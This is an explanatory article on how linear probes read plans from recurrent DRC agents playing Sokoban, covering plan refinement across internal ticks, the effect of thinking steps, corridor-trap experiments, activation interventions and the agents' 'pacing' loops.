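# How probe-readable plans change across the internal thinking steps of recurrent planning agents

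## What are these agents, and how does a probe read a plan from them?

Recurrent planning agents are game-playing neural networks that run the same block of layers several times before each move. They learn from reward alone, without a built-in search procedure or the rules of the game. Yet some do well at puzzles in which a careless move can't be undone, and do even better with extra time before the first move. Researchers have therefore tested whether these networks form plans by using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a network's internal activity to predict facts such as where the agent will walk next. The plan that a probe extracts becomes more accurate from one internal pass to the next. Most of the evidence comes from one game, Sokoban, and one family of networks, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC).

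### Sokoban

Hiroyuki Imabayashi invented Sokoban in 1981. The player walks around a grid of floor squares and walls and has to bring every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. Unless that corner is a target, the level is lost, though the player can keep moving until the episode ends. *Solving Sokoban with forward-backward reinforcement learning* (2021) lists such deadlocks, long solutions and the large number of possible moves among the reasons the game is hard for automated solvers.

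Irreversible mistakes also make Sokoban a test of planning. *PACE* (2026), a paper on decision timing in agents, explains the game's emphasis on planning by contrasting it with sliding-tile puzzles, where the player can always go back. A simple rule such as "push the nearest box onto the nearest target" often fails in Sokoban because the first box may block the way for the others. In the experiments in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a program generated a new level for each episode so that an agent could not rely on memorizing particular puzzles either.

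Later work mostly uses Boxoban, a fixed collection of generated levels. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained their agents on these levels in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and released the levels. Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. Walls fill the outer ring, leaving 8×8 squares for play. The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels, kept as the generator produced them. The medium set includes only levels that a small trained agent failed to solve in ten attempts, and the hard set includes only levels that a stronger agent failed to solve in ten attempts.

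### The DRC agent

At the time, planning agents usually combined a model of their environment with a search algorithm, or had an architecture that imitated one. Guez and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether a general-purpose network could plan without either. Their agent is "model-free", meaning it has no explicit model for predicting how a move will change the board. It learns directly which actions lead to reward.

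The DRC works as follows. An encoder, made of convolutional layers, turns the observation at environment step t into an array i(t). This array goes to a stack of D ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory, and it has learned gates that control how much of the memory to keep, how much to overwrite and how much to pass on. A ConvLSTM lays this memory out as a grid and computes each update with small sliding filters. The memory array of a layer is its cell state. In the agents that matter here it holds 32 numbers, one per channel, for each square of the board. At every update,

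new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × new content

and the layer's output is the output gate times a squashed copy of the cell state. The gates and the new content depend on the encoded observation, on the layer's own previous output and on the output of the layer below. The bottom layer has no layer below it and receives the top layer's output from the previous pass instead.

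What sets the DRC apart from an ordinary recurrent network is that it runs this stack N times before each move. Let s stand for the cell states and outputs of all the layers together, and f for one pass through the stack. Then

s(t,0) = s(t−1)

s(t,n) = f(i(t), s(t,n−1)) for n = 1, …, N

s(t) = s(t,N)

The encoded observation i(t) and the weights inside f are the same in all N passes. No new information arrives from the game between passes, so any difference between the state after pass 1 and the state after pass 3 comes from the network's own computation. The network computes an action only after the last pass, when it combines the top layer's output from that pass with the encoded observation to produce a score for each action and an estimate of the reward still to come. The state after an earlier pass can therefore affect behaviour only through the states that follow it.

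The filters are three squares wide, so applying one layer once spreads information only to neighbouring squares. Information about a distant wall takes several applications to arrive this way. As a shortcut, each layer also receives a summary of every channel over the whole board, which the designers call pool-and-inject.

The notation DRC(D,N) gives the number of layers, D, and passes, N. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered test levels after a billion training steps. In the same comparison, an agent with a learned model of the game solved 84%, and a network with ordinary LSTMs, which do not keep the layout of the board, solved 74%. Newer recurrent agents have followed this design. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), for example, examines ConvLSTM agents with 256 channels and uses the same kind of probe to look for plans in them.

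Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. Their agent coped with unfamiliar levels, learned from limited data and gained from extra time, which were their three criteria. This evidence is indirect. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) pointed out that complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, and looked inside the network instead.

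### Ticks, environment steps and thinking steps

The units of time in this research are easy to confuse. An environment step is one turn of the game, in which the agent receives an observation and outputs one action. A tick is one pass of the recurrent core (one application of f). A thinking step is an environment step at the start of an episode in which the agent receives the same board again and cannot move. The network still computes an action at the end of a thinking step, but the experimenters do not carry it out.

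DRC(3,3) runs three ticks per environment step, so in normal play it makes its first move after tick 3. Five thinking steps add 15 ticks on an unchanged board, which delays its first real move until after tick 18.

The number of extra ticks depends only on N. Over the same five thinking steps, a DRC(1,9) runs 45 extra ticks and a DRC(9,1) runs 5, although all three designs apply a ConvLSTM layer 45 times. Ticks are therefore useful for following one agent through time but poorly suited to comparing agents of different designs.

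### Linear probes and directions

A linear probe is a classifier without hidden layers. Researchers train it after the agent itself has finished training, on recorded activations. Let g be the activations that go into the probe. For each class k the probe has a vector of weights w(k) of the same length as g, and it computes a score, or logit, by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up:

logit(k) = w(k) · g

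The class with the highest logit is the prediction.

With 32 channels, the activations on one square are a point in a 32-dimensional space, and w(k) is a direction in that space. The logit measures how far the point lies along that direction, so changes at right angles to w(k) don't affect it. Interpretability researchers describe concepts as directions in this sense. If a network represents "a box will leave this square upwards" linearly, then how far the activations lie along some vector indicates whether the statement is true. There are reasons to doubt the stronger claim that the direction is fixed, meaning that the same vector represents the concept at every tick and every step.

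Although the probe has one direction per class, its predictions do not determine each direction individually. Adding the same vector u to all five class vectors changes every logit by the same amount, u · g, so the prediction stays the same. The probe therefore separates UP from NEVER by the difference between their two vectors.

Bush and colleagues kept their main probe, the 1×1 probe, as small as possible. It predicts a square's label from the 32 channel values at that square in one layer's cell state. With five classes, it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, and it uses the same weights on all 64 squares. It cannot compute a route itself because it has no access to the neighbouring squares, so if it predicts a route correctly, the network must already have done most of the computation. A larger 3×3 probe also takes in the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights.

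To train the probes, the team ran the trained agent for 3,000 episodes and recorded the cell state after the last of the three ticks in each environment step. This produced 106,600 board positions, or about 6.8 million labelled squares. They fitted separate probes for each of the three layers, repeated each fit from five random starting points, and tested the probes on 1,000 more episodes with different levels.

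### The two plan concepts

A plan in Sokoban has to cover the paths of the agent and the boxes. Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with a grid-shaped memory would store these paths square by square, so they defined two concepts. For each square, Agent Approach Direction gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and Box Push Direction gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept takes one of five values: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT or NEVER.

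A five-square corridor shows how the labels work. The agent starts at the left end, with a box in the middle and the target at the right end. The agent solves the level by walking right three times.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents at the start | agent | empty | box | empty | target |
| Agent Approach Direction at the start | NEVER | LEFT | LEFT | LEFT | NEVER |
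| Box Push Direction at the start | NEVER | NEVER | RIGHT | RIGHT | NEVER |
| Agent Approach Direction after two moves | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER | LEFT | NEVER |
| Box Push Direction after two moves | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER | RIGHT | NEVER |

After two moves the agent is on square 3 and the box on square 4, so only one step and one push remain. If the agent were to cross a square twice, the label would describe the earlier crossing until it had happened, and the later one from then on. (The paper's wording wavers a little. It also describes the classes as directions of movement, which would turn LEFT into RIGHT in the agent's rows. This renames the classes and has no effect on the scores.)

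The labels come from what the agent later does, so they cannot be filled in until the episode is over, and the same board may receive different labels if a different agent plays it. A high probe score therefore means that the probe's predictions match the agent's later behaviour, even if that behaviour is poor. If the agent later pushes a box into a corner, that push is the correct label, and a probe that predicts a sensible alternative is wrong. Likewise, if the network drops an early route for a better one during its thinking steps, the early route counts as an error.

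The probe's predictions for all squares at one tick form the decoded plan. This plan is a map of arrows that doesn't show when the agent will follow each one, although in practice the arrows tend to join into paths from the agent to the boxes and from the boxes to the targets. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores an ordered list of moves. They trained probes with 10,240 weights on a layer's entire cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These large probes only slightly outperformed a probe on the raw board, which suggests that the network does not store its plan as a list, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can extract.

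### Scores and baselines

On most boards, the agent will never touch most of the squares again, so plain accuracy is misleading. If four in five squares are labeled NEVER, a classifier that always outputs NEVER is right 80% of the time without detecting any plan.

Researchers therefore use the macro F1 score. For a single class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the probe finds. The F1 score combines them as

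F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the five classes, so that each direction counts as much as NEVER does. The classifier that always answers NEVER scores 0.89 on that class and zero on the other four, which gives a macro F1 of about 0.18.

The real figures follow this pattern. For Agent Approach Direction, the 1×1 probe on the top layer has an F1 of 0.98 for NEVER and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the four directions, with an average of 0.85. Bush and colleagues also trained a baseline probe that receives only the raw observation of the square (whether it holds a wall, a box, a target and so on) instead of the cell state. Its F1 is 0.90 for NEVER, 0.23 for RIGHT and zero for the other directions, with an average of 0.23. The gap is similar for Box Push Direction. *Interpreting planning in model-free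 RL*, an online summary of the same project, reports scores above 0.86 in every layer, against 0.25 for the baseline.

A single square's contents give little hint of the direction in which anything will cross it, so a baseline that receives only that square is bound to do badly. The comparison with larger probes is more informative. Widening the input from one square to 3×3 doubles the baseline's score for Agent Approach Direction from 0.23 to 0.46, but raises the score of the probe on the top layer's cell state only from 0.85 to 0.90. The network evidently stores most of what it has computed about a square at that square's own position.

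Controls of this kind also matter outside games. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies linear probes to language models to predict the token (a word or part of a word) several places ahead. On general text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead does no better than guessing from token frequencies.

Even a probe that scores well can be finding information that the network does not use, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) stress in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check that the behaviour changes accordingly. Both teams ran such interventions.

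### The two trained agents

Most of what researchers know about decoded plans in Sokoban comes from two trained networks. Both are DRC(3,3) agents with 32 channels per layer, trained on the 900,000 unfiltered levels. The networks differ in other respects, and the two teams used different probes.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 8×8 grid with a symbol for the contents of each square | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square |
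| Length of training | 250 million transitions | about 2 billion environment steps |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Input to the main probe, per square | 32 values: the cell state of one layer | 192 values: the cell states and outputs of all three layers |
| Label for the agent's path | next move onto the square | next move off the square |
| Levels for probe training | unfiltered | hard, without the first five steps of each episode |

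These differences make it unwise to compare the scores directly. Taufeeque and colleagues report an F1 of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions, on hard levels that require longer plans. The agent score may be lower partly because of the label they chose. Bush and colleagues also tried a label for the agent's next move off a square, and their 1×1 probes predicted it less well than the move onto the square. The two teams' results are easiest to compare for boxes, where both use the next push off a square as the label.

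Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps because the plan is still forming then, so they trained their probe on plans that had mostly settled. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on all environment steps, but only on the last tick of each. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the longer-trained network to identify which channels hold the plan and which filters extend it.

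## How does the decoded plan change from tick to tick in Sokoban?

In the first few ticks of an episode, the decoded plan is short and often wrong. Over the next ticks it gains arrows, loses some wrong ones and comes closer to what the agent later does. Bush and colleagues measured this by keeping the agent still for five environment steps and decoding its plan at every tick. They had trained the probes on the last tick of ordinary steps, and the scores at that tick show how much of a plan the probes can decode from each layer.

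### Scores at the last tick

Averaging the per-class scores that Bush and colleagues publish gives the following macro F1 values. The last column is the raw-observation baseline.

| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent Approach Direction, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push Direction, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
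| Box Push Direction, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

All three layers score far above the raw observation, but the 1×1 scores do not rise steadily from the bottom layer to the top. For boxes, layer 2 scores highest, and the top layer does no better than the bottom one. Bush and colleagues infer that every layer holds the plan and that the network refines it as it repeatedly runs through the layers. The scores support the first inference. Testing the second requires measurements at different ticks, because the layers would also score alike if they merely passed on a finished plan.

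F1 is less even than the averages suggest. For boxes, the bottom layer's F1 is 0.90 for LEFT and 0.80 for UP. In the top layer, UP is highest at 0.88 and LEFT is lowest at 0.81. In layer 2, all four directions are between 0.91 and 0.93. The bottom layer also gains the most from the larger probe, so it seems to store some of its information about a square one square away.

On individual boards, Bush and colleagues found fewer mistakes in the box routes than in the agent's path. The mistakes in the agent's path were mostly in stretches where it walks without pushing a box, and nearly all of them disappeared at later steps. The team suspects the network plans the box routes first, then fills in the walking between them.

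### Fifteen ticks on an unchanged board

The main experiment covered 1,000 episodes. Each began with five thinking steps, so the network ran 15 ticks before the agent could move. After every tick, the team applied the 1×1 probes to the top layer's cell state and compared the decoded plan with what the agent later did.

Keeping the agent still during thinking steps makes the ticks comparable. Each square's correct label is the same at tick 1 as at tick 15, so only a change in the network's activations can change the probe's score. In ordinary play, the correct labels change with every move, and little is left to predict towards the end of an episode.

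The macro F1 rises over the 15 ticks for both concepts. Bush and colleagues plot this without listing the values, and a second plot shows a rise in each of the three layers. In their conference slides, they say the agent benefits from time to think because its plan becomes more accurate.

The F1 score rises as the decoded plan includes more of the correct route. Suppose a box has to travel six squares to the right, and the decoded plan contains only the last two of the six arrows. Precision for RIGHT is 1 because both arrows are correct, and recall is 2/6, so F1 is 0.5. With four correct arrows F1 is 0.8, and with all six it is 1. The score also rises when a wrong route disappears, since every wrong arrow lowers the precision of its class.

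The rising curve shows that, on average, the decoded plans get closer to what the agent will do, though an individual plan may not improve at every tick. The plans do not necessarily become better solutions, because what the agent will do is a good solution only on levels it solves. The probes were trained only on the last tick of each step, so part of the low score at early ticks could arise because the agent stores the plan differently then.

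### How individual plans change

To examine individual plans rather than averages, Bush and colleagues hand-built levels with easy-to-follow box routes and drew the decoded plan after each tick. One level has a box at the upper left, a corridor below it and a target near the centre. After the first tick, the plan decoded from layer 2 is to push the box down into the corridor and then right along it to the target. This is the shortest route, but it cannot work, because the agent would have to stand to the left of the box to push it right, and the box itself blocks the way there. The box would also cut the agent off from another box and target at the lower left.

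Over the following ticks, a longer route replaces the arrows through the corridor, avoiding it while still letting the agent reach everything it needs. The plan changes faster in another level, where the plan decoded from the top layer begins with the shortest route to a target, although the agent cannot get to the side from which it would have to push the box. That route is gone after the second tick.

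Other plans start out incomplete. In one level, a route grows backward from the target at the lower right and connects to a box by the fifth tick. Until then, the route does not start from any box, so the last pushes appear on the map before the first ones. An ordered list of moves could not easily look like this.

Routes also grow forward from boxes, and in some levels their forward and backward parts meet in the middle. Several routes can grow during the same tick. The network's filters act on all squares of the board at once, whereas a conventional search program typically extends one candidate at a time. Bush and colleagues compare the process to bidirectional search, which searches from the start and the goal at the same time. Sokoban suits this method because the boxes and targets are obvious places to begin.

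Sometimes two routes conflict. In one example, the plan decoded during the first three ticks sends two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes can't reach any other target, so the plan would make the level unsolvable. During ticks 4 and 5, the plan changes to send the other box to a different target. In ordinary play, the agent would have made its first move before this correction.

These examples show that such changes happen, but not how often, because Bush and colleagues designed the levels for this purpose and present five cases of each pattern. They also describe the replaced routes as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. The arrows alone cannot settle this, because a crude first guess might also change as information about distant walls arrives, without the network evaluating it. Taufeeque and colleagues looked in their own agent for a stored estimate of each plan's value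 and did not find one. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value.

### Plans on unfamiliar boards

If an ongoing computation produces the decoded plan, the plan should respond when the board changes. Bush and colleagues tested this by adding a wall mid-episode, which never happens in training. The wall blocked the route in the plan at that moment. In all five examples, the plan's arrows shifted over the next few steps from the blocked route to another route to the same target.

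Removing a wall had a less consistent effect. It opened a shorter route than the planned one, and the plan switched to that route in three of the five examples but kept the old one in the other two. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as finished and stops working on them, which would explain why it reacts less reliably to a new shortcut than to a new obstacle.

They also gave the network boards with five or six boxes instead of four, and boards without a player. It still formed routes from boxes to targets in both cases. But on some of the boards without a player, the plan later disappeared, and the team does not know why. So more ticks do not always lead to a more complete plan, at least on boards this different from the training boards.

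### Growth in plan length

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the plan in their longer-trained DRC(3,3) with two measures that do not depend on the agent's later actions. The first is the total length of the chains formed by starting at each box and following the decoded arrows from square to square until they break off. The second is the number of squares where the probe predicts a push. Both measures increase over the thinking steps, as does the F1 of the box probe. Their plots also show growth across the three ticks within an environment step.

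In this agent, the plan becomes both longer and more accurate. Both measures are useful because a plan could grow longer by heading for the wrong target, and F1 could rise merely because wrong arrows disappear.

In ordinary play, the agent sometimes walks in a loop back to where it started without touching a box. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues compared steps inside these loops with steps outside them, taken from the same point in other episodes.

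| Box plan on hard levels | Inside loops | Outside loops |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Average rise in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Average growth in length per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

As in a thinking step, no box moves during a loop, so the network has no new box positions to plan around. The plan still grows by about two squares per step, or roughly two-thirds of a square per tick. The faster growth inside loops is harder to interpret because plans at the start of a loop are worse and have more room to improve, and matching the steps by time does not remove this difference. The rates for the two kinds of step also overlap.

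The same team examined the much smaller DRC(1,1). Its box probe reaches an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels, compared with 86.4% for the DRC(3,3) on hard ones. The probe does well on near-future pushes but less well on distant ones. Even in this small network, the plan gets longer and more accurate over the thinking steps.

### Agents with more ticks or more layers

The DRC(1,1) runs only one tick per step, so its plan must improve from step to step. Bush and colleagues made a similar comparison with two larger agents, the DRC(1,9) and the DRC(9,1). They trained both for 100 million transitions, less than half as many as for their main agent.

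| | DRC(3,3) | DRC(1,9) | DRC(9,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training transitions | 250 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Unseen levels solved | 97.3% | 84.9% | 94.2% |
| Ticks in five thinking steps | 15 | 45 | 5 |
| Layers with a clearly readable agent path | all three | the only layer | 8 and 9 |
| Layers with clearly readable box routes | all three | the only layer | 6, 7 and 8 |

In the DRC(1,9), the F1 for both concepts rises over the 45 ticks. The DRC(9,1) runs only one tick per step, but the plan in its eighth layer becomes more accurate with each thinking step. It also takes more environment steps to arrive at a plan than the other two agents. Refining a plan therefore doesn't require several ticks per step. The network can continue refining it at the next step because its cell state carries over.

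The DRC(9,1) differs from the main agent in where the plan is readable. A 1×1 probe can decode little from its lower layers, and the box routes become readable two layers before the agent's path. This order is consistent with the suspicion that the network plans for the boxes first.

A rising curve does not always bring much practical benefit. With five thinking steps, the DRC(1,9) solves only 0.8% more of the medium levels, while the DRC(9,1) solves 5.3% more.

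Bush and colleagues also trained an agent without memory, a ResNet that sends the observation once through a series of 24 blocks. The 1×1 probes for box directions improve from block to block until about the tenth, and those for the agent's directions until about the sixteenth. Both then get worse, so a plan can also become harder to read as computation goes on. In two of four boards that the team drew, the box plan was complete by the tenth block. Each block has its own weights, so the network can improve a plan within a single pass without repeating the same computation. The team calls these results preliminary.

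### When refinement appears in training

An agent that has only just begun to learn has no plan to refine. To find out when the ability arises, Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their main agent, called a checkpoint, after every million transitions up to 50 million. They gave each checkpoint five thinking steps in 1,000 episodes and calculated

gain = macro F1 at tick 15 − macro F1 at tick 1

Because the labels depend on how an agent behaves, the team fitted new probes to every checkpoint, using episodes that this checkpoint had played.

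The gain appears early in these 50 million transitions for both concepts. The probes' ordinary scores at the last tick also do most of their rising in the same period, although at 50 million transitions they are still somewhat below the finished agent's. The network evidently learns to improve a plan over several ticks at about the same time as it learns to form one, long before training ends at 250 million transitions.

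The team then compared the gain with behaviour. For each checkpoint, they counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved with five thinking steps but not without them. Checkpoints with a larger gain tended to solve more of these extra levels, as we would expect if the agent used the improved plan. This is only a correlation, and almost everything about a network improves early in training. But the gain is the difference between the probe's scores at two ticks of the same network, so an improvement that raised both scores equally would not change it. This makes the gain more informative than the probe's score at a single tick, which also rises with the number of extra levels solved.

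The timing is similar in the agent trained by Taufeeque and colleagues, which developed most of its benefit from thinking steps within the first 70 million of about two billion environment steps.

### Rediscovery by AI research agents

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung tried a different kind of check. They gave a group of AI agents the game and a trained Sokoban agent, and asked whether the Sokoban agent forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. The AI agents were not given the paper by Bush and colleagues and had no web access. They worked in Station, a software environment in which language models choose their own research questions, run experiments and read one another's reports. Each of the three runs began with six agents, built on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

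Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the original paper into 11 findings. Another language model then judged which of these the final reports stated and supported with evidence. Each run had three reports, and the model graded each report three times, for 27 gradings in all. On average, the reports contained 8.33 of the 11 findings.

| Group of findings | Number of findings | Average share recovered |
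|---|---|---|
| Probes can read future moves | 4 | 99.1% |
| How the plan forms and changes | 4 | 63.9% |
| Changing the plan changes behaviour | 3 | 60.5% |

Refinement across ticks was one of the four findings about how the plan forms and changes. Du and Chung publish only the score for the whole group, but this is enough to work out a minimum for refinement. The score was 63.9%, or 69 of the 108 judgements (four findings in each of 27 gradings). They also mention that the AI agents failed to discover that plans grow from boxes and targets at once, which was another of the four findings. If no grading credited the agents with that finding, the other three share the 69 positive judgements, with at most 27 each. At least 69 − 27 − 27 = 15 gradings, more than half, then counted refinement as recovered, and the true number may be much higher.

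Du and Chung also gave the task to two other AI research systems, Codex Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2, with at least as much time for experiments. Depending on the model behind them, these systems recovered only 6.1% to 19.2% of the findings, and hardly any of those about how the plan forms. One of the original paper's authors assessed six of the reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the automatic grader on 64 of 66 judgements.

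The study is not fully independent of the original paper, because Stephen Chung is an author of both. The original paper appeared in April 2025, and some of the language models have training data that extend to January 2026, so those data may include its results. The models could not have scored highly from memory alone, because the grader required experimental evidence for each finding. But the AI agents studied a trained network that Du and Chung supplied, so their work supports only the analysis of that network. The evidence that other networks refine their plans comes from the networks that Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues trained separately.

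## What does extra thinking time before the first move change?

The decoded plan improves while the agent waits to move, and the agent then plays better. With a few thinking steps, it solves levels that it would otherwise have made unsolvable with an early push. The gain is modest on ordinary test levels and much larger on levels that researchers designed to penalize a hasty first move. If the agent waits too long, it loses some of this gain.

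### Success with and without thinking steps

Guez and colleagues ran the original test by replacing up to ten moves at the start of an episode with actions that did nothing, which gave the network more passes over the same board. Across five DRC networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, they found an improvement of about 5%. A network with ordinary LSTMs did not improve, so repeating the computation doesn't help every recurrent network.

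Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test with their own DRC(3,3). Six thinking steps raised its success on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, from 76.6% to about 81.3%, but success fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Their later paper on path channels attributes the same 4.7% gain to showing the network the first observation ten times. They seem to have mixed up two experiments, because the 4.7 comes from their test with six steps, while ten was the maximum in the test by Guez and colleagues, who report only a rounded 5%.

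The net gain hides some losses. The next table compares how the same levels turned out with six thinking steps and with none.

| Outcome with six thinking steps | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, but not solved without thinking | 6.87% |
| Solved both ways, in fewer moves with thinking | 18.98% |
| Solved both ways, in the same number of moves | 50.16% |
| Solved both ways, in more moves with thinking | 5.26% |
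| Not solved, but solved without thinking | 2.23% |
| Not solved either way | 16.50% |

With extra thinking time, the agent solves about three new levels for every one it no longer solves. It also finds shorter solutions to many levels it could already solve. In one example, the agent without thinking steps walks back and forth several times before it starts pushing, but after six thinking steps it goes straight to the first box. On half of the levels, the extra time does not change the result.

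### Levels that benefit

To find out what the newly solved levels have in common, Taufeeque and colleagues computed the shortest solution to each level with A*, a standard search algorithm. The more thinking steps the agent needed before it first solved a level, the longer the shortest solution tended to be. The number of positions A* had to examine did not predict the thinking steps needed well, so levels that are hard for a conventional search program don't necessarily take this network longer. The small DRC(1,1) also solves more levels with extra time, but the solutions to these levels do not get longer as the thinking steps increase. It seems to be limited by the length of plan it can form, which extra time does not increase.

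The agent solves some levels with six thinking steps that it fails with none, and on many of them a greedy start is a mistake. Without thinking time, it places its first box about four steps too early across these levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) add in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary of the same research, that with thinking time the agent places the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner. The delay of the first three is more informative than the earlier fourth, which follows almost automatically from selecting levels that the agent never finishes without thinking time.

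In one level, the agent makes the mistake when it has no thinking steps. It first pushes one box a square to the right, then pushes a second box towards its target. This cuts a third box off from the only target left for it, so the level can no longer be solved. After six thinking steps, the agent pushes the second box first, which leaves room for the other two.

Extra thinking time may do more than prevent one bad push. Even without thinking steps, the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box, so the network already has some time to compute before then. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with moderate confidence, that the extra thinking steps let the network develop its plan far enough to find a solution that isn't short-sighted.

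### The corridor experiment

Ordinary levels differ in too many ways to show how long a particular piece of foresight takes, so Bush and colleagues built levels around a single trap. Each level has a corridor with one entrance and, at the far end, a box and a target. A second target is on the entrance square, with a second box beside it, and the agent starts next to that box. One push puts the nearby box on the entrance target and earns an immediate reward, but it also blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the far box. To solve the level, the agent has to push the nearby box out of the way and enter the corridor.

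The team made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and gave the agent zero to five thinking steps. The table shows how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels.

| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(Where the paper discusses these results, it gives the second length as 4. The set contains no corridors of that length, so the result must belong to the corridors of length 6.)

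The agent needs one more thinking step, or three ticks, for every four additional squares. This rate is rough because the agent can start moving only after a whole environment step, and because solving half of the levels is an arbitrary threshold. But the trend is what we would expect if the network's computation had to progress along the corridor before the far end could affect the first push.

In five levels with corridors of length 14, Bush and colleagues drew the path that the probe predicted for the agent after each thinking step. After the third tick, when the agent would normally move, the path has the agent walk straight into the nearby box and push it onto the entrance target. Meanwhile, another piece of path is growing backward from the box at the far end. Once this piece reaches the entrance, the first part of the plan changes so that the agent pushes the nearby box aside. The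 agent solves all five levels with thinking steps and none without them.

Distance alone is unlikely to explain the delay, because information about the far box can reach the entrance before the agent's first ordinary move. The network's filters pass information to all eight neighbouring squares each time it applies a layer, and walls do not stop them. A DRC(3,3) applies its layers nine times per environment step, and no two squares on an 8×8 board are more than seven squares apart, counting diagonally. Connecting the box to the entrance along the corridor, which has to bend if it is 14 squares long, takes longer.

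### Supplying the missing part of the plan

The corridor drawings show that the plan changes when the backward path arrives, but not that its arrival causes the change. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues made another 200 levels with the same kind of trap, called Cutoff levels, from eight rotated or reflected versions of 25 hand-designed levels. The agent begins one square further from the box at the entrance. It solves none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them.

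The team then left out the thinking steps and tried to write the missing piece of plan into the network. For a square with activations g, they replaced g with

g + α × w(k)

where w(k) is the probe's vector for class k, and α sets the strength of the change. They repeated this at every tick until the agent moved the box at the entrance, and counted a success whenever the agent solved the level. There were three versions:

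- The agent-only version added an Agent Approach Direction vector on the entrance square, for the direction in which the agent would step into the corridor.
- The box-only version added a Box Push Direction vector on the square with the nearby box, for the push that moves it out of the way.
- The combined version did both.

With these changes, the agent could solve levels that it otherwise solved only after thinking. Random vectors served as a comparison. The agent-only version reveals the most about planning because it adds only the arrow that the backward path would eventually have brought to the entrance, without specifying what should happen to the box. If the agent then pushes the box aside, the rest of the network must have computed that the greedy push conflicts with this arrow. The box-only version's success reveals less because it comes closer to specifying the correct move.

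The results also depended on the layer. In layer 2, the agent-only version worked very well, but the box-only version did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box-only version was much more successful than the agent-only one. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts within its plan in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, and that layer 3 then updates the box routes. The results fit this explanation, but they could also arise if layer 3 had more direct influence on the next move.

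These interventions are stronger evidence of a link between the decoded plan and the benefit of thinking time than the correlation across training checkpoints is. But the levels tested had one known trap and one known remedy. On an ordinary medium level, nobody can say in advance which arrow is missing. The changes also lasted for many ticks, while during real thinking steps the network has to produce and maintain the arrow itself.

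### Pacing

The agent sometimes delays its first push even when it isn't forced to wait. The DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has no action for waiting, but it sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. The team calls such a loop a cycle and the behaviour pacing. On the medium levels, they counted 13,702 cycles after merging overlapping ones, and most began within the first five steps of an episode. This seems surprising at first, because the agent loses 0.1 points of reward per step and a cycle leaves the board unchanged, so training should have eliminated the behaviour.

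They argue that training favours pacing because it gives the network time to improve its plan before an irreversible push, but pacing could have other causes. On a hand-built level with two equally good paths, the agent took three steps right, returned and then went left, which looks more like switching between plans than waiting for one. The agent also tends to walk in circles until time runs out after making a level unsolvable. It is therefore unclear how many of the early cycles have to do with planning.

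The state of the plan offers some evidence. On hard levels, the F1 of the decoded box plan is 17 points lower at the start of a cycle than at matching times in other episodes, and then rises faster. On medium levels, where the difference in speed is measured more precisely, F1 rises by 1.40 ± 0.06 points per step during cycles and 0.84 ± 0.04 outside them.

These are averages over overlapping distributions, and in some cycles the plan improves no faster than in ordinary play. Taufeeque and colleagues take this to mean that some cycles are accidents. The overlap doesn't cast doubt on the difference between the averages, at least on medium levels, but it does mean that we can't tell what a particular cycle is for from how fast the plan improves. The effect of any one cycle is also small. Over four steps on a hard level, a plan would gain about 3.8 points in a cycle and 2.4 outside it, and the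 extra 1.4 points make up little of the 17-point gap at the start.

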